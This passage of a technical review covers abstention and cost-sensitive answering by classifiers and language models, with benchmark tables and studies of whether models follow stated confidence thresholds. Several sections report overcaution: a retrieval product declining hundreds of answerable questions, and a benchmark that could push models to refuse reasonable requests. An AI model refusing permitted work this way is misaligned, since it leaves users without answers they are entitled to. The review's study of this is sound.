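| Route everything | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Route if stated confidence is at least 0.5 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
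| Route if at least 0.6 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Route if at least 0.7 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| Route if at least 0.8 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| Pass everything to a person | 0% | – | 1.000 |

The cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.6 rather than 0.8 because the classifier's probabilities were too low. Gupta had already chosen 0.6 on a separate set of tickets. The table implies that the classifier was right on about 85% of tickets when its stated confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, and on about 73% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6. A true probability of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a stated confidence of about 0.6. For each of the four classifiers, choosing the threshold on separate tickets cut the cost by 35% to 38% compared with routing everything.

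Gupta then gave 1,000 of the test tickets to four language models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models. Each model had to name a queue and state its confidence, once with 24 worked examples in the prompt and once without. The best of the eight set-ups, Haiku with examples, was right 47.7% of the time, against 87.9% for the best trained classifier on the same tickets. The stated confidences were much too high. GPT-4o-mini with examples reported 100% for every ticket but was right on 45.9% of them.

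To correct this, Gupta used 500 other tickets to measure how often each model was right at each level of stated confidence, then applied the 0.8 threshold to the corrected figures. Seven of the eight set-ups passed every ticket to a person. The eighth, Haiku with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly, for an average cost of 0.981, compared with about 2.6 if it had routed every ticket. If a model's original confidences don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the corrected ones won't either. GPT-4o-mini stated 100% confidence on every ticket, which the correction lowered to 48% throughout, so the only choices were to route every ticket or none.

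The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage because they saw the names of the queues but no definitions, and some names, such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project", are vague. The costs are also invented. When Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs with the logistic regression, including the original, the chosen policy had a lower cost than both routing everything and routing nothing in 14 of them.

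### Correct, wrong or no answer

A factual question has no fixed list of classes, because there are endless ways to be wrong. For short answers we can get round this by treating all wrong answers as one outcome. A system's reply is then correct, wrong or an abstention. Score these as 1, −*k* and 0, where *k* is the penalty for a mistake. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it earns

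*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The threshold is 50% for *k* = 1, 80% for *k* = 4 and 90% for *k* = 9. Gupta's ticket costs amount to *k* = 4, since a correct routing saves 1 compared with passing the ticket to a person and a wrong one costs 4 more.

Accuracy is the case *k* = 0. The threshold is then zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that this is true of several benchmarks developers use to compare their models. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25% on average and abstaining scores 0.

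Suppose that system X answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. System Y gets 600 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on the other 350. X has the higher accuracy, 70% against 60%. With a penalty of *k* points per wrong answer, X scores 700 − 300*k* and Y scores 600 − 50*k*, so Y is ahead once *k* is above 100/250 = 0.4. If Y is a version of X that abstains on 350 of the questions, then X got 100 of those right, or 28.6%. At *k* = 0.4, that is the chance of being right at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. At *k* = 4, X scores −500 and Y scores 400, so users who face that penalty would do better not to use X at all.

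Ravikumar applied the same scoring to published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
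| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth at *k* = 1, where none of the eight models beat a system that never answers. To beat it, a model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer must exceed *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50% at *k* = 1. The highest was o1-preview's 47%.

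At *k* = 2 the best of the eight was Claude 3 Sonnet, which was right on only 23% of the questions it attempted. It came first because it declined three quarters of all the questions and so made few mistakes. When every score is below zero, a system can move up the ranking by keeping quiet, and Ravikumar accepts that a leaderboard with a silent system at the top would be useless as a guide to what models can do. The suggested remedy is to publish scores over the whole range of thresholds. One number is enough to describe any such scoring rule, because any three scores *C* for correct, *A* for abstaining and *W* for wrong, with *C* above *A* and *A* at least as high as *W*, imply the threshold

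(*A* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

and rank systems in the same way as any other three scores with that threshold.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

If a test does not reveal its penalty for wrong answers, a model has to guess how cautious to be. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proposed telling the model the penalty. Moon (2026) restates their rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The prompt gives a threshold *t*, and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is above *t*.

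Other researchers write the same rule with different scores. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, give abstentions 0 and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake, which is the penalty *k* expressed in terms of the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for a wrong one. For a threshold of 75% the scores are:

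| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| He and colleagues | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from Moon's scores gives the last row, and dividing that row by 0.25 gives the middle row. All three versions therefore rank systems identically at any single threshold.

The two versions can rank models differently when scores are averaged over several thresholds. At *t* = 0.99, a mistake loses 99 points in the version with the growing penalty and 0.99 points in the other, so the strictest thresholds dominate the average when the penalty grows. He et al. ran into this when they trained a model on the scores, and they scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep the training stable.

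The version with scores of 1 − *t* and −*t* has a more familiar average. Suppose a model has confidence *q* in its answer and gives the answer whenever *q* is above *t*. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Averaging the score evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

∫ from 0 to *q* of (*y* − *t*) d*t* = *yq* − *q*²/2 = (*y* − (*y* − *q*)²)/2.

Apart from the halving and the credit for a correct answer, this is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Asking a model the same questions at many thresholds therefore measures the quality of its confidence without asking it for a probability, provided it follows the instruction. Models may not follow it well. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored lower than a system that always abstained would have.

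### A penalty for retrieval systems

Companies often connect a language model to their own documents. A *retrieval* system searches the documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes the answer. The buyer usually wants answers that come from the documents, and an admission when there is none. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products with a penalty of *k* = 4. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

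They took 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, collected one web page for each, and loaded all the pages into each product. They asked each product every question three times. Three language models judged the replies against reference answers and were unanimous in 98.9% of cases. The researchers did not tell the products about the penalty, so the test measures the caution the vendors built in.

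The page turned out not to contain the answer to 18 of the questions. The researchers kept these questions as "canaries" and gave a 4-point penalty for answering one, even correctly, because the model must have relied on its memory of its training data instead of the documents.

| Product | Correct | Declined | Correct among answers | Canaries answered | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 4 | Score, *k* = 9 |
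|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The OpenAI model without documents scored −1.933 at *k* = 4 because it was right on only 34% of the questions it answered. Among the three products, Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI scored highest at every penalty, and Gemini fell to last place at *k* = 9.

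That fall depends on the rule for canaries. Gemini answered 53 of them and got 33 right, while each of the other products got 6 right. If correct answers to canaries counted as correct, Gemini would score about 0.70 at *k* = 9 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.67, so Gemini would still be second. The order depends on eighteen questions in a thousand because the researchers penalized a correct answer from the wrong source as heavily as a false one. That penalty might suit a law firm that has to trace every statement to a file, but a person who only wanted the fact loses nothing from such an answer. The researchers suggest that the same habit of answering from memory would lead to invented answers on private documents, about which a model remembers nothing, but they did not test this.

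Too much caution also lowered scores. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times to answer questions whose answers were in its documents. At *k* = 4, an answer is worth giving if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Gemini answered nearly everything from the same documents and was right 97% of the time.

CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, and its product came last of the three at the penalty they chose. They also disclose that the other two products were instructed to decline when the documents had no answer but theirs was not, so its caution was its default behaviour.

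### Prices in dollars

The penalties in these tests are round numbers that somebody chose. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose to work them out in money. For each question, they add up

running cost + (price of delay × seconds) + price of an error, if the answer is wrong + price of an abstention, if there is no answer.

The price of an error is what the organisation using the system would pay to avoid one. If running costs and delay are the same whether the system answers or abstains, it should answer when (1 − *p*) times the price of an error is less than the price of an abstention, where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct. When an error costs $300 and asking a person instead costs $30, the system should answer if its answer is more than 90% likely to be correct.

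Zellinger and Thomson show how one might estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis from the average malpractice payout, about $500,000. A doctor makes about 100,000 diagnoses in the roughly 13.5 years between claims. If 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that is 1,000 errors per claim. About two thirds of claims follow a real error, so one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, and the average error costs $333. The estimate is rough, and elsewhere the paper gives "about $1,000".

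A bigger problem is that the calculation counts only the hospital's costs. It assigns no cost to 1,499 out of 1,500 errors, however much they hurt the patient. The German credit matrix similarly leaves out the cost to people whom the bank wrongly refuses. A hospital that used $333 to set its threshold would be protecting itself from lawsuits, and a patient might want it to be much more cautious.

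The paper's experiment compares reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, with models that don't. On 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the reasoning models made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. The extra expense is worth it when the price of an error exceeds the extra cost per question divided by the fall in the error rate. For example, if a model costs 5 cents more per question and makes 25 fewer errors per 100 questions, it is worth the expense when an error costs more than 20 cents.

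Zellinger and Thomson report a break-even price of an error of 20 cents in their results and 1 cent in their abstract. If someone has to spend five minutes redoing the task after an error, the error costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Delay matters more. When they priced waiting time at $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. They conclude that people should use the most capable model they can get for most serious work.

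That advice is based on tests of six models from 2024 and 2025 on mathematics problems with a single number as the answer. The framework includes a price for abstention, but the experiments never use it. The closest equivalent they test is a *cascade*, in which a cheap model passes the questions it is unsure about to an expensive one. Sending every question to the expensive model was usually better once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the expensive model alone at error prices of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B made more errors on its own than another of the cheap models, but its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, and a cascade relies on that confidence to decide which questions to pass on.

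### A benchmark with a cost for each question

A single cost for all errors may be good enough for a system with one job, but a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about both drug doses and cocktails, where errors are not equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 15,000 questions, each with its own error cost. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing data sets in fields such as medicine, law, programming and general knowledge. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a system should decline because they leave out necessary information or rest on a false assumption. Asking for the missing information or correcting the assumption also counts as declining.

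The scores, which the paper calls utilities, are a cost matrix with the signs reversed:

| | Question has an answer | Question should be declined |
|---|---|---|
| System answers correctly | +1 | – |
| System answers wrongly | −*L* | −*L* |
| System declines | −2 | +1 |

*L* is the cost of a wrong answer to that question. The −2 is for a needless refusal, which leaves the user to find the answer elsewhere.

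To set *L*, the researchers used *best-worst scaling*, which replaces ratings with comparisons. They made 18,750 groups of four questions and asked language models which question in each group would have the most serious consequences if an ordinary adult relied on a wrong answer, and which would have the least. Two models judged each group, and up to three more were added if the first two disagreed. A statistical model then converted these choices into a cost for each question. Lei and colleagues set the median cost at 2, citing psychological research that found people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The costs run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. A question about which drug to give a 51-year-old woman with tremors in both hands has a cost of 14.56, one about the legal meaning of hearsay has a cost of 4.77, and one about what two cocktails have in common has a cost of 1.07.

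As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between their ordering and the language models' was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of this correlation could come from broad differences between sources of questions, such as everyone thinking medical errors are worse than errors in puzzles. The researchers therefore shuffled the language models' scores within each source 9,999 times. No shuffle gave a correlation as high, so the two orderings also agree to some extent within a source, though this test doesn't measure how closely.

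The order of the costs is more reliable than their size. In the statistical model, if one question costs nine times as much as another, judges should pick it as the more serious in nine out of ten direct comparisons. The ratio reflects how consistently judges agree on which error is worse, and this may have little to do with how much worse it is. For example, every judge would say that losing $1,100 is worse than losing $1,000, so the method would make the first loss many times as bad. Agreement between two rankings cannot reveal this problem, and the largest costs have the most influence on the results.

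With a cost for each question, the threshold varies too. For a question that has an answer, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and declining earns −2, so the system should answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − 2) / (1 + *L*).

The threshold is 81% at the cost of the tremor question and 48% at the cost of the hearsay question. At the median cost of 2, it is zero, because a needless refusal then costs as much as a mistake.

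The benchmark's main score, *UtilityAUC*, also measures how well a system's confidence sorts its answers. The calculation starts with every response replaced by a refusal, then restores the real responses one at a time, most confident first, and plots the average utility at the start and after each step. UtilityAUC is the area under this curve, rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. A mistake made with high confidence goes in early and lowers more of the curve. Two systems with identical answers, and so the same accuracy, can therefore get different scores if one is more confident in its serious mistakes.

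### What the 20 models did

In the main comparison, Lei and colleagues did not ask for confidence. They gave every answer a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0, so the score depended on which questions a model answered and how well. They told all 20 models to answer only if they were confident and had enough information, and turned reasoning off or as low as it would go. Seven of the 20 results are:

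| Model | UtilityAUC | Right on questions with an answer | Declined when it should | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 61.7% | 91.9% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 71.9% | 86.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.773 | 67.4% | 83.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75.0% | 62.4% | 67.4% |
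| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 59.8% | 59.5% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the 20 models on questions that had an answer, but it came 14th overall, just behind the older GPT-5. It answered the question about tremors with "propranolol", while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came first, declined to answer. The benchmark counts Sol's reply as an error because the question gives no diagnosis. Propranolol is a standard treatment for essential tremor, a common cause of tremors, so a 14.56-point loss is debatable. Gemini was also sometimes too cautious, as when it declined the question about cocktails although the text it was given described both drinks as cocktails.

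Turning reasoning on raised accuracy on questions with an answer by 7 to 18 percentage points in the four models tested, but lowered the share of correct refusals by 9 to 24 points. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 for one model, fell by 0.06 for another and hardly changed for the other two. For work that includes questions a model should refuse, this counts against Zellinger and Thomson's advice to pick the most capable model.

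Asking models for their confidence helped more reliably. On a subset of 3,000 questions, ordering each model's responses by its stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07 for all five models tested, even though their answers stayed the same.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for a needless refusal. Lei and colleagues recalculated the scores with penalties from 0 to 64. Between 0.5 and 4, only a few neighbouring models changed places. The order began to shift at 8 and changed a lot from 16 upwards, where cautious models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped and Sol rose. They justify a fixed penalty by proving that it is equivalent to a limit on the total number of needless refusals, which an organisation might set because its support team can only handle so many follow-up requests. As with the error targets for classifiers that can reject cases, the penalty that matches a given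 limit depends on the questions, so an organisation can't copy this benchmark's penalty of 2.

### How much depends on the questions that should be declined

Half the questions in UtilityBench have no acceptable answer. The benchmark varies the penalty for refusals but not this share, which strongly affects the results. It mostly ranks models by how well they decline to answer. Across the 20 models, UtilityAUC has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of correct refusals and 0.18 with accuracy on questions that have an answer.

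The published figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen with a different mix. Suppose that every wrong answer costs the average of 5.1. The average utility per question is then:

| | Questions with an answer | Questions to decline | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.87 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −0.63 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Declining everything | −2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

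On the benchmark's mix of questions, Gemini does much better than Sol, which does worse than a system that declines everything. But Sol does better than Gemini on questions with an answer, and its overall average is higher if fewer than about 9% of questions should be declined. That threshold rises to 18% if mistakes on questions with an answer cost only 2 on average. In the retrieval test, 1.8% of questions had no answer in the documents. A service whose users mostly ask questions with an answer might therefore prefer Sol, even under the same costs that put it in 14th place.

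The share affects the right behaviour as well as the ranking. The threshold formula above assumes that the system knows the question has an answer. If there is instead a probability *r* that it should decline, refusing earns *r* − 2(1 − *r*) on average, and the system should answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − 2 + 3*r*) / (1 + *L*).

For a question of median cost, this reduces to *p* ≥ *r*, so the model should answer if a correct answer is at least as likely as an unanswerable question. The threshold is 50% when *r* = 0.5 and 2% when *r* = 0.02. A model tuned to do well on UtilityBench would learn to respond as if half of all questions were unanswerable, and it would turn down many reasonable requests from people who rarely ask such questions.

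The instruction to decline when unsure also made a large difference. Lei and colleagues ran four of the models without it, and all four answered more than 70% of the questions. Adding it raised their UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13. Lei and colleagues also tried a longer instruction, which was to consider how harmful a wrong answer would be, and to be helpful when the stakes were low and cautious when they were high. This is closer to what the threshold formula requires, but only one of the four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did better with it than with the simple instruction.

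## Whether language models act on the costs they are told

UtilityBench tested four models with an instruction to weigh the harm of a wrong answer, and only one did better than with a plain instruction to decline when unsure. A single score cannot explain such a failure, because doing well under a stated cost takes three abilities. The model needs a usable probability that its answer is right. It has to keep that probability the same when only the stakes change, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. It also has to compare the probability with the threshold that the costs imply.

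Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, so the threshold for answering is 75%. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60 − 120 = −60. If nothing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the best available score was 0, from abstaining throughout. But if 50 of its answers had a 90% chance of being right and the other 50 had a 30% chance, giving only the likelier 50 would have scored 45 − 15 = 30 on average. The score of −60 therefore doesn't show whether the model could have done better by answering only some of the questions than by abstaining throughout.

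Moon had this problem with 12 open models. At a threshold of 75%, all of them scored below a system that always abstains. When the prompt forbade abstaining, the models answered only 35% to 61% of questions correctly, so their low scores could have come from ignorance, poor decisions or both.

### Permission to abstain

The 12 models are versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions, half from the quiz collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The prompt stated the threshold and the score for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also compared prompts with and without one extra line, which told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the share of questions on which models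 abstained:

| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold with the line could easily mistake the 91% abstention rate for obedience to a strict rule.

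An abstention rate of 93% at the lowest threshold can't rise much. But Qwen3-14B, one of several extra models that Moon tested, had plenty of room to abstain more, and its rate changed by only 3 percentage points. Wording had a larger effect, with two paraphrases of the same 75% rule producing abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

Moon also checked each question separately. If a model's probability of being right doesn't depend on the threshold, a model that follows the rule will never decline a question at 50% and answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the 12 models broke this condition on 1% to 40% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. On those questions, either the model's probability changed with the threshold or its decision didn't follow the rule. A model that always abstains also passes this check, so passing is only weak evidence that a model follows the rule.

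### Supplying the probability

In each prompt, Moon showed a model its own answer to one of 50 questions and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule. The prompt included the chance that the answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that chance with the threshold. At a stated chance of 70%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. Moon measured how much less likely the model was to give the answer at the 90% threshold than at the 50% one in cases where the rule required a change of decision, then subtracted the same difference in cases where it required no change. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

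They did better, at 0.18, when Moon posed the same choice without a question attached. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had found a sharper contrast in models from 2024. The prompt offered 0 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for refusing, so answering could only lose points. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When the prompt described a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

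These models could do the arithmetic but mostly failed to use it while answering questions. Wu and colleagues tried asking for the answer, the confidence and the choice of whether to answer in three separate requests. On the science questions, when a mistake lost 8 points and a right answer earned 1, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still well below the 0 for refusing every question. When a right answer earned 8 points and a mistake lost 1, splitting the work lowered scores slightly, because the models refused questions on which even a blind guess was worth making.

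Models that succeed when given a probability may still fail without one. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on Moon's measure and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they withheld their own answers by only about 3 points.

### Whether the stakes change the probability

Moon's design cannot rule out that a model's probability shifts with the threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took 200 cases from 20 public data sets in fields such as finance, medicine and education, and described each in a few sentences. In one case, the model must decide whether to provide academic support to a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. Needless support costs 100 and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile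 if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

The researchers first asked for the probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the replies. In a new conversation, they gave the same description with the costs and asked for a probability and a decision. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs, which put the threshold at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. It also appeared in eight framings, such as an insurance purchase, a bet, or a choice between a sure payment and an uncertain one. The prompts never stated the threshold.

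Yamin and colleagues use two measures. *Belief distortion error* is the average change in the stated probability when the model is told the costs. *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply. Neither measures whether the probability is accurate, so a model that gave the student a 5% chance of dropping out, with or without the costs, and refused support would have no error on either, even if 5% was far too low.

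In a test of six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its own stated probability when the prompt asked for a short reply. Decisions made by coin toss would contradict it half the time. The costs also moved the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation between replies would explain. Asking the models to write out the calculation reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of them.

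The researchers then trained each model on the probabilities it had given when no costs were mentioned, paired with the decisions those probabilities imply. All six models trained to give short replies then contradicted their stated probabilities less often, and for five of them the rate on new subjects was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The training carried over less well to new framings. When it left out a whole class of framings, such as all the bets and trades, 16% to 43% of the decisions in that class still contradicted the stated probability.

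In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the prompts and added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the support would take. The right response to these prompts was to say which cost was missing and make no decision. With short replies, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases, although always replying that nothing was missing would have been right in 50%. Training raised the figure to between 85% and 99.7%, but the trained models then contradicted their own probabilities on 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Five of the six models did best when one trained version checked that both costs were present and another made the decision.

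### Larger models

Larger models respond more to stated stakes, though often by the wrong amount. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice and told four models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers had measured each model's confidence beforehand, using a prompt that offered no way to abstain. This confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether GPT-4o answered.

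GPT-4o did not take the threshold at face value, however. By the researchers' fitted formula, which also has a small term for the difficulty of the question, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence it therefore abstained half the time under a threshold of only 46%, and at 60% confidence under a threshold of about 10%. A model that followed the instruction would have answered in both cases. The multiplier, which should be 1, was 1.05 for a DeepSeek model, 1.49 for a Qwen model and 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma rarely abstained under the original prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. That choice probably overstates how well it responds to ordinary instructions.

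They also changed Gemma's internal activity directly. Adding a pattern taken from high-confidence answers lowered abstention to 7%, and adding the opposite pattern raised it to 66.5%. Confidence therefore seems to influence whether the model abstains, even where it applies the stated threshold badly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared four frontier models with and without a stated rule. At a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, each scored higher when the prompt stated the rule:

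| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This check helped at every penalty, so the models had not used all the available information in their own decisions.

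Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, responded much less to stated costs. They varied the penalty for a mistake from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points the threshold for answering is 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost everything. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so the models failed to apply the costs to a stable probability.

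The researchers then applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on those questions averaged 47 to 85 percentage points. This undercuts the paper's view that the models mostly have useful confidence and fail only to act on it.

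The two studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to say why one found a response and the other didn't. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold. That difference is probably not the whole explanation, because a small test by Kalai and colleagues with penalties gave similar results to their main test. The newest frontier models in these tests date from late 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

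### Better prompts and training

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They ask the model for an answer with a stated confidence, tell it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and give it five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. To check whether the model declines the right questions, they then make it guess on each one it declined. Their main measure is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which is 0 for random abstention and 1 for perfect abstention.

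The paper compares I-CALM with a simple rule that gives the same number of answers, picking those with the highest stated confidence. On PopQA, I-CALM scored 0.49 against the rule's 0.28 with Llama 3 8B, and 0.38 against 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With GPT-5 mini, the rule scored higher, 0.48 to 0.44. The paper's headline improvement of 28.7% is the average of the three percentage changes, and most of it comes from the 78% gain on Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

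The most informative result comes from extreme payoffs, which Zong and colleagues tried on GPT-5 mini. The table adds the threshold that each set of payoffs implies:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
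| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty for a mistake a hundredfold had almost no effect on the model's behavior. Raising the reward for abstaining had a clear effect, but when the reward was 40 points, the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers, even though always abstaining would have scored best.

Training models to follow a stated threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when a separate estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, which was not used in training, it answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from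 1% and 5%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives one reason why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, may fail to teach the rule. Training compares each response with others to the same question. If every sampled response is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the comparison provides no information about the threshold. The paper trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, with three runs of each, and found no consistent gain from making the reward depend on the stated threshold.

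### Applying the costs outside the model

A program can apply the rule instead of the model. Moon took the answer each model gave when it was not allowed to abstain, asked the model in a new conversation whether that answer was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "correct". Moon then calibrated this probability using questions with known answers, and the program gave the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded the threshold. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 models. The score is the gain over always abstaining, where a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold.

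| Threshold | Answered: model / program | Correct among answers: model / program | Score: model / program | Score with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

At 50% the program did better for all 12 models, mainly because it gave many more answers. At 75% the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 90% neither policy differed much from always abstaining.

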